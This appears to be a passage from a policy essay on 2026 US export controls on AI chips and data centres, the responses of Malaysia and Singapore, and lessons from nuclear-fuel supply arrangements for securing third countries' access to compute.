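The data-centre control, usually described as a measure against China, also covers other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries besides Macau, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia, Iraq, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zimbabwe. A start-up in Zimbabwe that rents computing power in South Africa is therefore under the same limit as Alibaba, although it is unlikely to need enough chips to reach it.

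The control also covers indirect service, so if a Malaysian company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client, the data centre has to count that capacity. A supplier must ask the data centre who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The control exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but not anything that generates text, images or software.

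### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The limit therefore works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

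The Vanguard USA cites a similar figure of about 750 chips. A newer chip with twice the TPP would cut that to about 380, so the same limit will allow fewer chips each year as hardware improves.

For an AI developer, 760 H100s are not many. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while a cluster of 10,000 would need about a month. A Chinese company that stays below the limit can still run trained models for many customers, but it cannot train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

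A company cannot get around the rule by splitting the chips between buildings if the sites share work or resources, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. It could in principle rent from several unconnected operators, but training one model across them would be slow and awkward.

### How the rule reaches chips already installed

Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for local banks. In 2027 one bank leaves, and a Chinese company wants to rent 1,000 of the chips. Although nobody moves or sells the chips, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs US permission first. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original purchase.

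Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". BIS does not claim it can switch the chips off. Its influence over installed hardware comes mainly from the owner's need to buy more, so it has the least influence over owners with no plans to expand.

The rule also reinterprets an older control. BIS now says that this control always covered chips exported for a data centre where a restricted company used more than half the computing power. Companies that understood it differently "should submit a voluntary self disclosure" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, just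 under the older control's threshold. But 49% of a site with 10,000 H100s is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new limit.

BIS's legal power to do all this is doubtful. WilmerHale points out that the agency used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. An American court might eventually narrow the rule, but a foreign data centre waiting for its next shipment of chips has little reason to bring the case.

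The rule can also affect countries that design their own chips. Factories that make advanced chips need a licence to ship them unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status. Israel is a close American partner and is not among the five countries.

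### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Malaysia probably has the most to lose in South-east Asia. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. That case assumed six months of disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. The government says it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. "We will comply," said Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, on 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

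Malaysia lacked information it needed to comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that he would pass on the requirements to all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). On 1 December he asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Washington will soon receive monthly reports on many of the same shipments. Farrell and Newman wrote about governments that watch others through a network, and Malaysia was asking one such government about its own imports.

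Malaysia's records are weak partly because of its own rules. It requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to name their users. Since July 2025, it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. The Vanguard USA reports that the minister now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could help the US carry out checks on companies in Singapore. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to evade them. The same day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and they agreed to work on arrangements for "continued trusted access" (Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Singapore has more to offer than Malaysia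 in negotiations, since Wong says the government knows exactly how the chips in its data centres are used.

Neither government threatened to retaliate. Almost any retaliation available to them would also drive away American investors, and the rule gives them a reason to cooperate, because BIS will take that into account when it decides on licences.

The rule burdens some organisations in each country more than others. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that operators with Chinese customers would suffer most. He also listed "anyone who wants to own their own chips", including telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider would notice less. The rule is therefore hardest on those trying to depend less on American companies.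 It also makes renting from those companies look safe, although closing a cloud account is easier than recalling chips.

Financing can stall before any licence is refused. Hendrichs expected delays of months and said lenders would wait if nobody could tell them when the chips would arrive. Some Malaysian deals were on hold before the rule came out.

### Caps, lists and a remark

The November rule formally ended a very different system, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued this rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It put about 120 countries in a middle group and gave each a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count toward the allowance, and a company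 could receive more than twice the new 12 million TPP limit each year without a licence. According to JD Supra, suppliers still had to notify BIS before shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. The middle group included all five countries named in November, as well as Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Many governments disliked the caps, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them. One advantage of a cap is that a country's planners know the limit. The new rule sets no ceiling for Malaysia or Brazil, so neither can tell from the text whether it will end up with far more than 50,000 chips or far fewer.

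The rules have also kept changing. According to The Jakarta Post (2026), the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule created an opening for Chinese companies outside China. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS stated in guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since November 2023 (Mondaq, 2026). The exemptions for the UAE followed in July and the restrictions on five other countries in November. A data centre takes years to build and pay for, so an operator who started in early 2025 has already faced several versions of the rules.

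Gulf states have relied on deals with the United States for access to chips. The United States and the UAE signed an AI framework in May 2025, under which BIS approved chips for the UAE on the understanding that it would make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group generally reserved for close allies, citing the UAE's support for American military operations among other reasons.

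Even so, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips sent to the UAE unless every recipient is on an approved list of Emirati government agencies, eight large American technology companies and two companies based in the UAE. The two UAE-based companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). Other Emirati companies have to apply through a procedure that BIS has not defined, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026). A&O Shearman adds that applications for the UAE start with a presumption of approval, which the five November countries do not get. The UAE has paid for better terms than Malaysia's, but its two approved companies may have to negotiate again within months.

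Both systems steer foreign governments towards American operators. On 20 November, Trump spoke against American data centres abroad. If officials turned that remark into a rule, Malaysia and Brazil would lose their only licence-free route to advanced chips, and eight of the companies on the UAE's list might have to stop building there. The remark may only have been an aside about keeping jobs and power stations at home, but foreign governments and their lenders have to treat it as a possible policy.

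The five countries are still much better off than China, whose companies face a presumption of denial for the best American chips. The gap is smaller for older chips. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets BIS consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, if an independent laboratory checks the chips first and shipments stay below half the volume sold to American customers. A Thai university and a Chinese company therefore both need a licence for an H200, but the Chinese company must meet many more conditions.

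### Is there evidence of diversion?

American law keeps the best chips from Chinese companies because the models they train could help China's armed forces or hackers. The security argument for controls on third countries is that if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Malaysia, the ban mostly raises the company's costs. Washington therefore has to control access to the chips in third countries or accept a large gap in the ban.

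There is good evidence of renting, which most people thought was legal until recently. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Not all of that capacity runs AI chips, but the new limit of 760 H100s would use less than one megawatt, so the renting would be important even if the estimate were far too high.

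Evidence of smuggling is more mixed. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that authorities suspected contained controlled Nvidia chips and had gone to Malaysia. WorldECR (2025) reported that BIS then published eleven warning signs of diversion for exporters. Hendrichs says that most reported cases over the past two years passed through South-east Asia. The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Johnson cites reports that a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed says its business was lawful.

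Malaysia said in March 2025 that it had found no evidence that the servers in the Singapore case contained advanced Nvidia chips, and Huang said that year that there was "no evidence" of diversion (Taipei Times (2025)). Johari said in November 2026 that he had still seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips. These statements are weak evidence against diversion, because Huang was selling the chips and a government that does not know who imports them is unlikely to notice when they are re-exported.

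In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1% of its chips. Wong attributes the gap to companies recording their purchases in Singapore and having the chips shipped straight to other countries. This is a common trade arrangement, so the gap, though often cited as evidence, does not by itself show where the chips ended up. It does give investigators a reason to trace them.

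Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025. Four days later, the Commerce Department put Singapore on the list.

The evidence supports the control on data centres better than the licence for five countries. Large-scale renting by Chinese companies is common, and the data-centre control targets it directly, even when the company renting to them is American. The five-country licence covers every non-American buyer, so a Brazilian hospital needs one even if it has no Chinese customers. Defenders of the licence can reply that smugglers use companies that look like ordinary buyers, and that only a check before each sale will catch them. That is a fair point about a trading company founded last year, but much less convincing about a national university,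 and BIS could exempt such universities and similar buyers without weakening the check on the others.

### China's means of pressure

China's strongest position is in minerals. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, and carmakers in Europe, India and Japan soon ran short of magnets, although the dispute was between China and the United States.

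In October 2025 Beijing went further and announced a rule covering goods made abroad, modelled on American chip rules. These goods would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. China suspended the rule after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Without the suspension, a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Brazil could have needed approval from both China and the United States.

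This fits Farrell and Newman's theory at least as well as the American cases do. Refining is a hub, Beijing has authority over it, and Chinese officials can see from licence applications who is buying what. But the pressure is slower than that of the June directive, which took effect the same day. A shortage of minerals would first affect companies such as TSMC and ASML, which hold stocks, and a country that only runs AI models might not notice for months.

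Chinese hardware creates dependence much as American hardware does. A data centre with Huawei chips needs Huawei's software, repairs and replacements, and the Chinese government could order the company to stop supplying them. A shortage is perhaps more likely than a deliberate cutoff, because Huawei makes so few chips that foreign customers could have to wait behind Chinese ones. Buying from Huawei can also anger the US government, which warned in May 2025 that using the company's Ascend AI chips anywhere might break American export rules. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

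China has the weakest hold on other countries through its models, at least for now, because most of the leading ones are open-weight. An order from Beijing like the June directive would stop new downloads from Chinese sites and close Chinese-hosted services, but copies already downloaded abroad would keep working.

A downloaded model does not receive new knowledge or fixes unless its user can retrain it, and the next version may not be open. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba, already keep their strongest models closed. In 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok, and it could add frontier models in the same way. Chinese developers would then lose foreign users, so Beijing has a good reason to leave the models open for as long as it wants those users.

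## What would make access harder to take away?

A foreign government can close a cloud account within a day, but it cannot delete a model that somebody has already downloaded. Most other arrangements fall between these two, and four tests help compare them:

- Who can end the access? One government may be able to do it alone, or several may have to agree.
- On what grounds? An agreement may list them or leave the choice to the supplier.
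- With how much notice? Users need enough time to find a replacement.
- What still works afterwards? Some users keep most of their service, while others lose all of it.

Foreign users of Fable 5 did badly on all four in June 2026. Washington alone decided to end their access, gave no notice or detailed explanation, and left them without a working copy.

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. A country that buys a reactor needs fuel for decades, few countries can make that fuel, and exporters worry that the fuel could help someone build a bomb.

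### How India lost its fuel supplier

Under a 1963 agreement, General Electric built two reactors for India at Tarapur. The United States promised to supply them for 30 years with low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for weapons. India promised to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993, so it could not arrange a second supplier. Foreign minister P. V. Narasimha Rao described these terms to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, in *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981).

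India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1978, Congress passed a law requiring foreign buyers to open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors from September 1980. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. President Carter approved two more shipments in June 1980, totalling about 40 tonnes according to ThePrint, but only one had arrived by the following April. American officials then suggested ending the agreement by mutual consent.

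In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over on the same terms. Rao told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that by October the French wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, a condition India had already refused to accept from the Americans (*Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). France did supply the fuel, but declined to continue after the original 30 years, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). France kept the reactors running for about a decade, but it shared many of Washington's concerns.

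Washington also stopped selling spare parts. A 1993 magazine article reprinted by Shivanand (2007) reports that this forced India to cut each reactor's rated output by nearly a quarter, from 210 to 160 megawatts. A data centre that owns its chips could also lose capacity if its supplier stopped sending parts.

India's supply was due to continue until 1993 under the 1963 agreement, but Congress could end it earlier by passing a law, on grounds that neither government had agreed to.

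### What later agreements promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and offers access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they keep to the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. They also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

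But Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell to another, and it provides no remedy if a supplier refuses. Governments still dispute what the right covers, and *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the Inalienable Right to Nuclear* (Pandey, 2026) traces this dispute to the treaty's wording. India never joined the treaty, so it could not have relied on the article. A similar "right to AI" would give third countries an argument against a cutoff, but it would not guarantee them chips.

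The NPT's withdrawal clause is more specific. A country that wants to leave must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain why. That is too little time to build a data centre, but enough for many users of a closed model to switch to another.

Washington and Delhi wrote a more detailed agreement in 2007, known as the 123 agreement after a section of American law. The text is in the US State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), and the agreement took effect in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. It deals with several of the problems India had at Tarapur:

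- Washington supports an Indian fuel reserve to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetime.
- If supplies stop anyway, the two governments will convene other suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them.
- If officials cannot process a licence application within two months, they must explain why on request. A refusal, or a delay of more than four months, lets the other government call for urgent consultations within 30 days.
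- Either side must give a year's written notice, with reasons, to terminate the agreement.
- A government that takes back equipment or fuel must first pay its market value and the costs of removing it.

Even so, the United States kept a lot of discretion. Each government carries out the agreement under its own laws and licence requirements, so a future Congress could cause the same problem again. A government that has given notice may also stop cooperating early if it decides that consultations cannot settle the matter. The agreement leaves disputes to negotiation, with no court or arbitrator.

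Compensation is uncertain too. In *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, Chellaney (2010) criticises a later deal on recycling used fuel because Washington promised only to "consult" about compensation if it suspended its consent. India's own obligations would continue.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps an emergency stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this is enough to power a large city for three years. NEI Magazine's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* reports that governments and other donors gave $150 million to set up this fuel bank and run it for 20 years.

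The IAEA's director general decides whether a country may buy fuel, using criteria that the agency's board of governors has approved. The IAEA lists five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station.
- The country cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
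- The board is not considering any problem with inspections in that country.
- The country has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the fuel.

The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank, may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and may not enrich, reprocess or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement.

The IAEA's uranium bank would offer little security if the original supplier could veto each sale. IAEA staff therefore wanted uranium that the agency could release without the supplier's consent (Arms Control Association, 2015).

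These conditions would have excluded India in 1980, because it refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. Countries under suspicion are the most likely to lose a supplier, but they are also the least likely to qualify for the bank's reserve. Excluding them makes the bank more acceptable to exporters, though it then protects mainly countries that others already trust.

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no country had requested fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. The lack of requests alone doesn't show whether the market works well, the bank's conditions are too strict, or suppliers see less point in a cutoff when a reserve exists.

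### How chips differ from uranium

Stockpiling spare chips would be a poor way to copy the fuel bank, because chips lose value even when unused, whereas uranium keeps for years in a steel cylinder. Sahdev (2026) estimates in the opinion column *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that a GPU becomes outdated within a few years and is close to scrap after about eight.

AI chips also come from fewer makers than nuclear fuel does. The 2007 agreement could name Russia, France and Britain as alternative suppliers of fuel, but TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, and American export rules apply to its factories.

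Even the owner of a chip needs help to keep it running. EuroHPC, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers, will own a new Dutch AI machine. But its tender, *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026), also includes maintenance of the hardware and software by the supplier.

Inspectors have an easier job with uranium than with AI chips. Low-enriched uranium needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, but people can use the same chip to translate medical records or plan a cyberattack.

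A data centre that is cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has until they fail, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel and eventually has to stop without new deliveries.

### Six ways to secure access

The table applies the four tests to six options. The entries describe typical arrangements, and the details would depend on the contract or treaty.

| Option | Who can end it | On what grounds | With how much notice | What still works |
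|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee with notice and review | The supplier's government | Those in the agreement, unless the law changes | Perhaps a year | Everything until the notice runs out |
| Nationally owned chips | Nobody abroad, but suppliers can stop parts and updates | Whatever the supplier's law allows | Often none | The chips, until they fail |
| Regional compute pool | The host country or the members together | The pool's rules | Whatever the members agree | The country's share |
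| Multilateral reserve | The reserve's governing body | Failure to meet its conditions | Whatever its rules require | A limited emergency supply |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once downloaded | None | Not needed | The downloaded version, if the country has chips |
| Buying from both powers | Either power, for its own part | Two different sets | Two different periods | The other power's part |

A contract with a cloud company offers limited protection because the company has to obey its own government. A guarantee between governments could be stronger, especially if it copied the licensing deadlines from the 2007 nuclear agreement. It could also exempt chips already delivered from new rules. A similar exemption would have helped India in 1978, and this one would prevent a repeat of the November rule's effect on installed chips. To avoid a later argument about compensation, the supplier's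 government could deposit the compensation money in advance with a bank in a third country.

India's public GPU scheme shows the difference between having chips in a country and owning them. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.1 billion) over five years. By June 2026 it had arranged access to more than 45,000 GPUs, which researchers and start-ups could rent for about 65 rupees (around 70 US cents) an hour, according to the Financial Express article *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

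Private providers supply these chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 successful bidders and lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google among the makers. All five are American, so having several suppliers protects India if one company fails but not if Washington restricts exports. The Indian government has also ordered an AI system of its own, as ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

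Indian users seem to need far fewer GPUs than the scheme offers. By the end of July officials had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU use for 237 projects. The scheme's 45,000 GPUs could supply that in less than nine days, although the approved total may leave out larger grants to developers of Indian models. Financial Express also quotes a report that nearly 80% of the scheme's GPUs are unused. Much of the demand goes to global cloud companies, which suggests that buying chips does little for security unless hospitals, banks and ministries can run their services on them.

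European countries have gone further in sharing machines. EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs in operation in January 2026 and expected another 27,104, according to Axner (2026). Most of the new ones are in JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live* reports that it cost €500 million, half of it from the EU and half from Germany. This works out at about €21,000 per chip.

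The next stage is much larger. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. The headline investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that EuroHPC and 18 countries plan to buy computing time together. EuroHPC has extended the bidding, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays industry doubts that enough companies will rent capacity to train their own models.

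A pool like this protects members better against being cut off by a cloud company than against a chip embargo. The gigafactories' operations must stay under EU jurisdiction, but the chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. These letters would not override an American export order.

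A pool also needs an emergency procedure. Some applications to use EuroHPC's current machines go through a month of peer review, according to Pelegrin (2026). A month is reasonable for a research project but far too slow for a hospital that has just lost its cloud provider.

No multilateral compute reserve seems to exist yet. Because stored chips age, a reserve would make more sense as a working data centre. It could sell computing time cheaply to customers who agree to leave at short notice, then give their capacity to a country that has lost its supplier. The chips' export licences would have to cover those emergency users from the start. Otherwise Washington could treat each change of use as a new transfer and veto it, a problem the IAEA avoided with its uranium reserve.

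Such a reserve would cost much more than the fuel bank. At JUPITER's price, 10,000 chips would cost about €210 million. Pelegrin puts the cost of a gigafactory with more than 100,000 chips at €4–5 billion, or up to €50,000 per chip including the rest of the site. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cost up to €500 million. If the reserve replaced its chips every five years, it would need four sets over 20 years.

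Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a country to protect its access to AI. It can store copies at home with the software needed to run them, and it doesn't necessarily need many chips. Socket AI's EKA-1, developed with IndiaAI support to work without an internet connection, has 26 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 52 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Larger models need several chips, and a busy public service needs many copies running at once.

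A stored model is useful insurance against losing access only if somebody has tested it. A ministry should run its main services on the stored model for a day every few months and check whether the results are good enough. It should also look for hidden flaws, though no test can find all of them. The best closed models may be more capable than the stored one, so some services would get worse after a switch.

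Buying from both powers makes a country less likely to lose all access but more likely to lose some of it. If each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and the two decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and the chance of losing at least one is 19% (1 − 0.9²).

The decisions may not be independent, though, because Washington objects to the use of Huawei's AI chips, and buying them could itself provoke an American cutoff. Programs written for Nvidia's chips also need changes before they run well on Huawei's, so a country that wants its Chinese chips to serve as a backup has to maintain two versions of its software.

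### A country loses 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a middle-income country uses 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, and rents all of them from one foreign company. Its supplier's government then orders the company to stop. With no preparation, the country loses everything at once. The comparison below considers three ways it could have prepared. All the figures in this list are assumptions:

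- Hospitals and other essential services need 2,500 accelerators.
- Replacements take 18 months to arrive. (EuroHPC expects gigafactories to open within 18 months of selection, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).)
- Without spare parts, 10% of the remaining accelerators fail each year.
- The country has local copies of its data and of suitable open-weight models.

In the first arrangement, the country still rents all 10,000 but is guaranteed one year's notice. In the second, it owns 3,000 and rents the other 7,000.

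In the third, it rents 8,000 and has a share of 2,000 in a pool of 10,000 that it owns with four neighbours. A member that loses its supplier may use 4,000 from the pool, provided the other members still have their suppliers.

| Arrangement | Day 1 | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's notice, and the supplier honours it | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One year's notice, and the supplier ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
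| 3,000 owned | 3,000 | 2,700 | about 2,560 |
| Pool, and only this country loses its supplier | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Pool, and all five countries lose theirs | 2,000 | 1,800 | about 1,710 |

If the supplier honours it, the guarantee provides the most computing. Over the 18 months, the country gets 10,000 accelerators for 12 months, or 120,000 accelerator-months, compared with about 50,000 from the chips it owns. But hospitals then have no computing for the last six months. With its own chips, the country can keep essential services running throughout, though research has to stop. Its stock would drop below 2,500 chips after about 21 months, so it could cope with a delay of only three months in getting replacements.

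The pool works well if the neighbours are unaffected, because they can lend capacity and still get spare parts, but badly if one decision hits the whole region. The November rule named four South-east Asian countries at once, so members of a pool there could easily have run short at the same time.

At the prices above, the 3,000 owned accelerators would cost roughly €60–150 million, before electricity and staff. The country would get better protection by combining them with a year's notice on the rented 7,000. It would then have all 10,000 for the first year. If spare parts also kept coming during that year, it would have about 2,850 when replacements arrived. If the supplier broke its promise, the country would still have its own 3,000.

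These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If essential services needed 5,000 accelerators, neither the owned chips nor the pool would be enough. The order might also apply to closed models, so a country that owned chips but had not stored a usable model could have no model to run on them.

### Does secure access protect dangerous users?

A government that cannot withdraw access loses one way of stopping dangerous use. By 1976, for example, American officials could no longer deny that India might have used American-supplied materials in its nuclear test, according to Sarkar's *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (2019). The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argues that India had breached the 1963 agreement and that Washington was entitled to suspend fuel deliveries. It urges Washington to do so before 1993, when there would be no more deliveries to suspend.

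But the pressure did not achieve its main aim. India refused to sign the NPT or open all its sites, kept Tarapur running and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The plutonium for the 1974 test had come from a research reactor elsewhere, so the cutoff mainly hurt a power station that inspectors were already monitoring. The cutoff may still have discouraged other countries from testing, but that effect is much harder to measure.

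For AI, how strong the objection is depends on what the country is using. If criminals are using a closed model to attack a hospital, the developer can cut off their access within minutes, and any guarantee that prevented this would be reckless. Refusing to sell new chips works far more slowly. Access to an open-weight model can't be withdrawn after release, so the danger has to be considered beforehand.

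The amount of compute also matters. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 3,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months, which justifies some monitoring of the owned reserve in the example. A training run 100 times larger would take the same chips about 26 years, so the reserve would not let a country build a model that large in secret. A supplier could reasonably offer firm guarantees for a few thousand chips that run public services and keep more control over very large clusters.

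Revocable access can also make enforcement harder. A government that fears a sudden cutoff has a reason to buy chips through middlemen and hide how many it has. If it could keep its access by following known rules, it would have less to lose from honest reporting.

### Ending access only for a proven breach

A compromise would allow a cutoff only after an independent body had found a serious breach. The 2007 nuclear agreement contains a weaker version of this rule. If one government wants to terminate because the other has violated an IAEA inspection agreement, a "crucial factor" is whether the IAEA's board has found non-compliance. If the government cites a breach of the 2007 agreement itself, both governments have to consider whether the breach was accidental and whether it was serious enough to count as "material" under international treaty law. But the government seeking termination still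 makes the final decision.

An AI agreement could go further and make the independent finding compulsory. The grounds might include re-exporting chips, training a model above an agreed limit, refusing inspections, or failing to stop an attack from a data centre after a warning. The United States and China could each have a seat on the deciding body, as long as neither had a veto. Both already sit on the IAEA's board, where neither can decide a case alone.

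A full investigation would be too slow for a cyberattack, so the supplier would need a limited emergency power. If somebody used 200 rented accelerators to break into a hospital network, the supplier could suspend those 200 at once and send its evidence to the panel within two days, while the other 9,800 kept running. If the panel did not find a breach within two weeks, the supplier would have to restore access and pay for the interruption. Without such a deadline, a government could keep a "temporary" suspension in place for years, much as the United States delayed India's fuel.

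Evidence is a harder problem, because a government may know about a breach only from spies or intercepted messages and will not want to share that intelligence with a panel of foreigners. It could let a few security-cleared members see the material in private, or give the panel enough information to order an inspection. If it refused both, it would have to let the access continue or break the agreement openly.

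Third countries would also have to provide much better information. The IAEA can report that it found no diversion because countries keep accounts of their nuclear material and admit inspectors. Malaysia, whose government does not know who imports its Nvidia chips, could not yet offer similar proof. A country that wanted this protection would need a register of its large chip clusters and their main users. It could send the register to the panel rather than directly to Washington or Beijing, so that neither power had a complete picture of its data centres.

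No panel could force a great power to resume supplies, but a deposit held in a third country would make it expensive to ignore a ruling. Renting 10,000 replacement accelerators for 18 months, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would cost about $260 million, which is a rough guide to the size of the deposit. The money would help only if the country that lost access could find accelerators to rent, so it would still need some chips and models of its own.

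Washington and Beijing have little reason to give up their freedom to act unless they get something in return. An American guarantee could make buyers less likely to turn to Chinese suppliers, and the register would help investigators find smuggled chips. China could also gain customers by guaranteeing supplies of hardware and minerals. Both powers would probably resist outside review of their most advanced technology, so a first agreement is more likely to cover modest amounts of compute for hospitals, schools and other public services.

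## How could non-aligned countries take part in decisions?

A country that owns chips and stores models can still be the last to learn that a foreign company's AI agent has entered its computers. This happened to Australia in 2026, even though it is a close US ally with its own AI Safety Institute.

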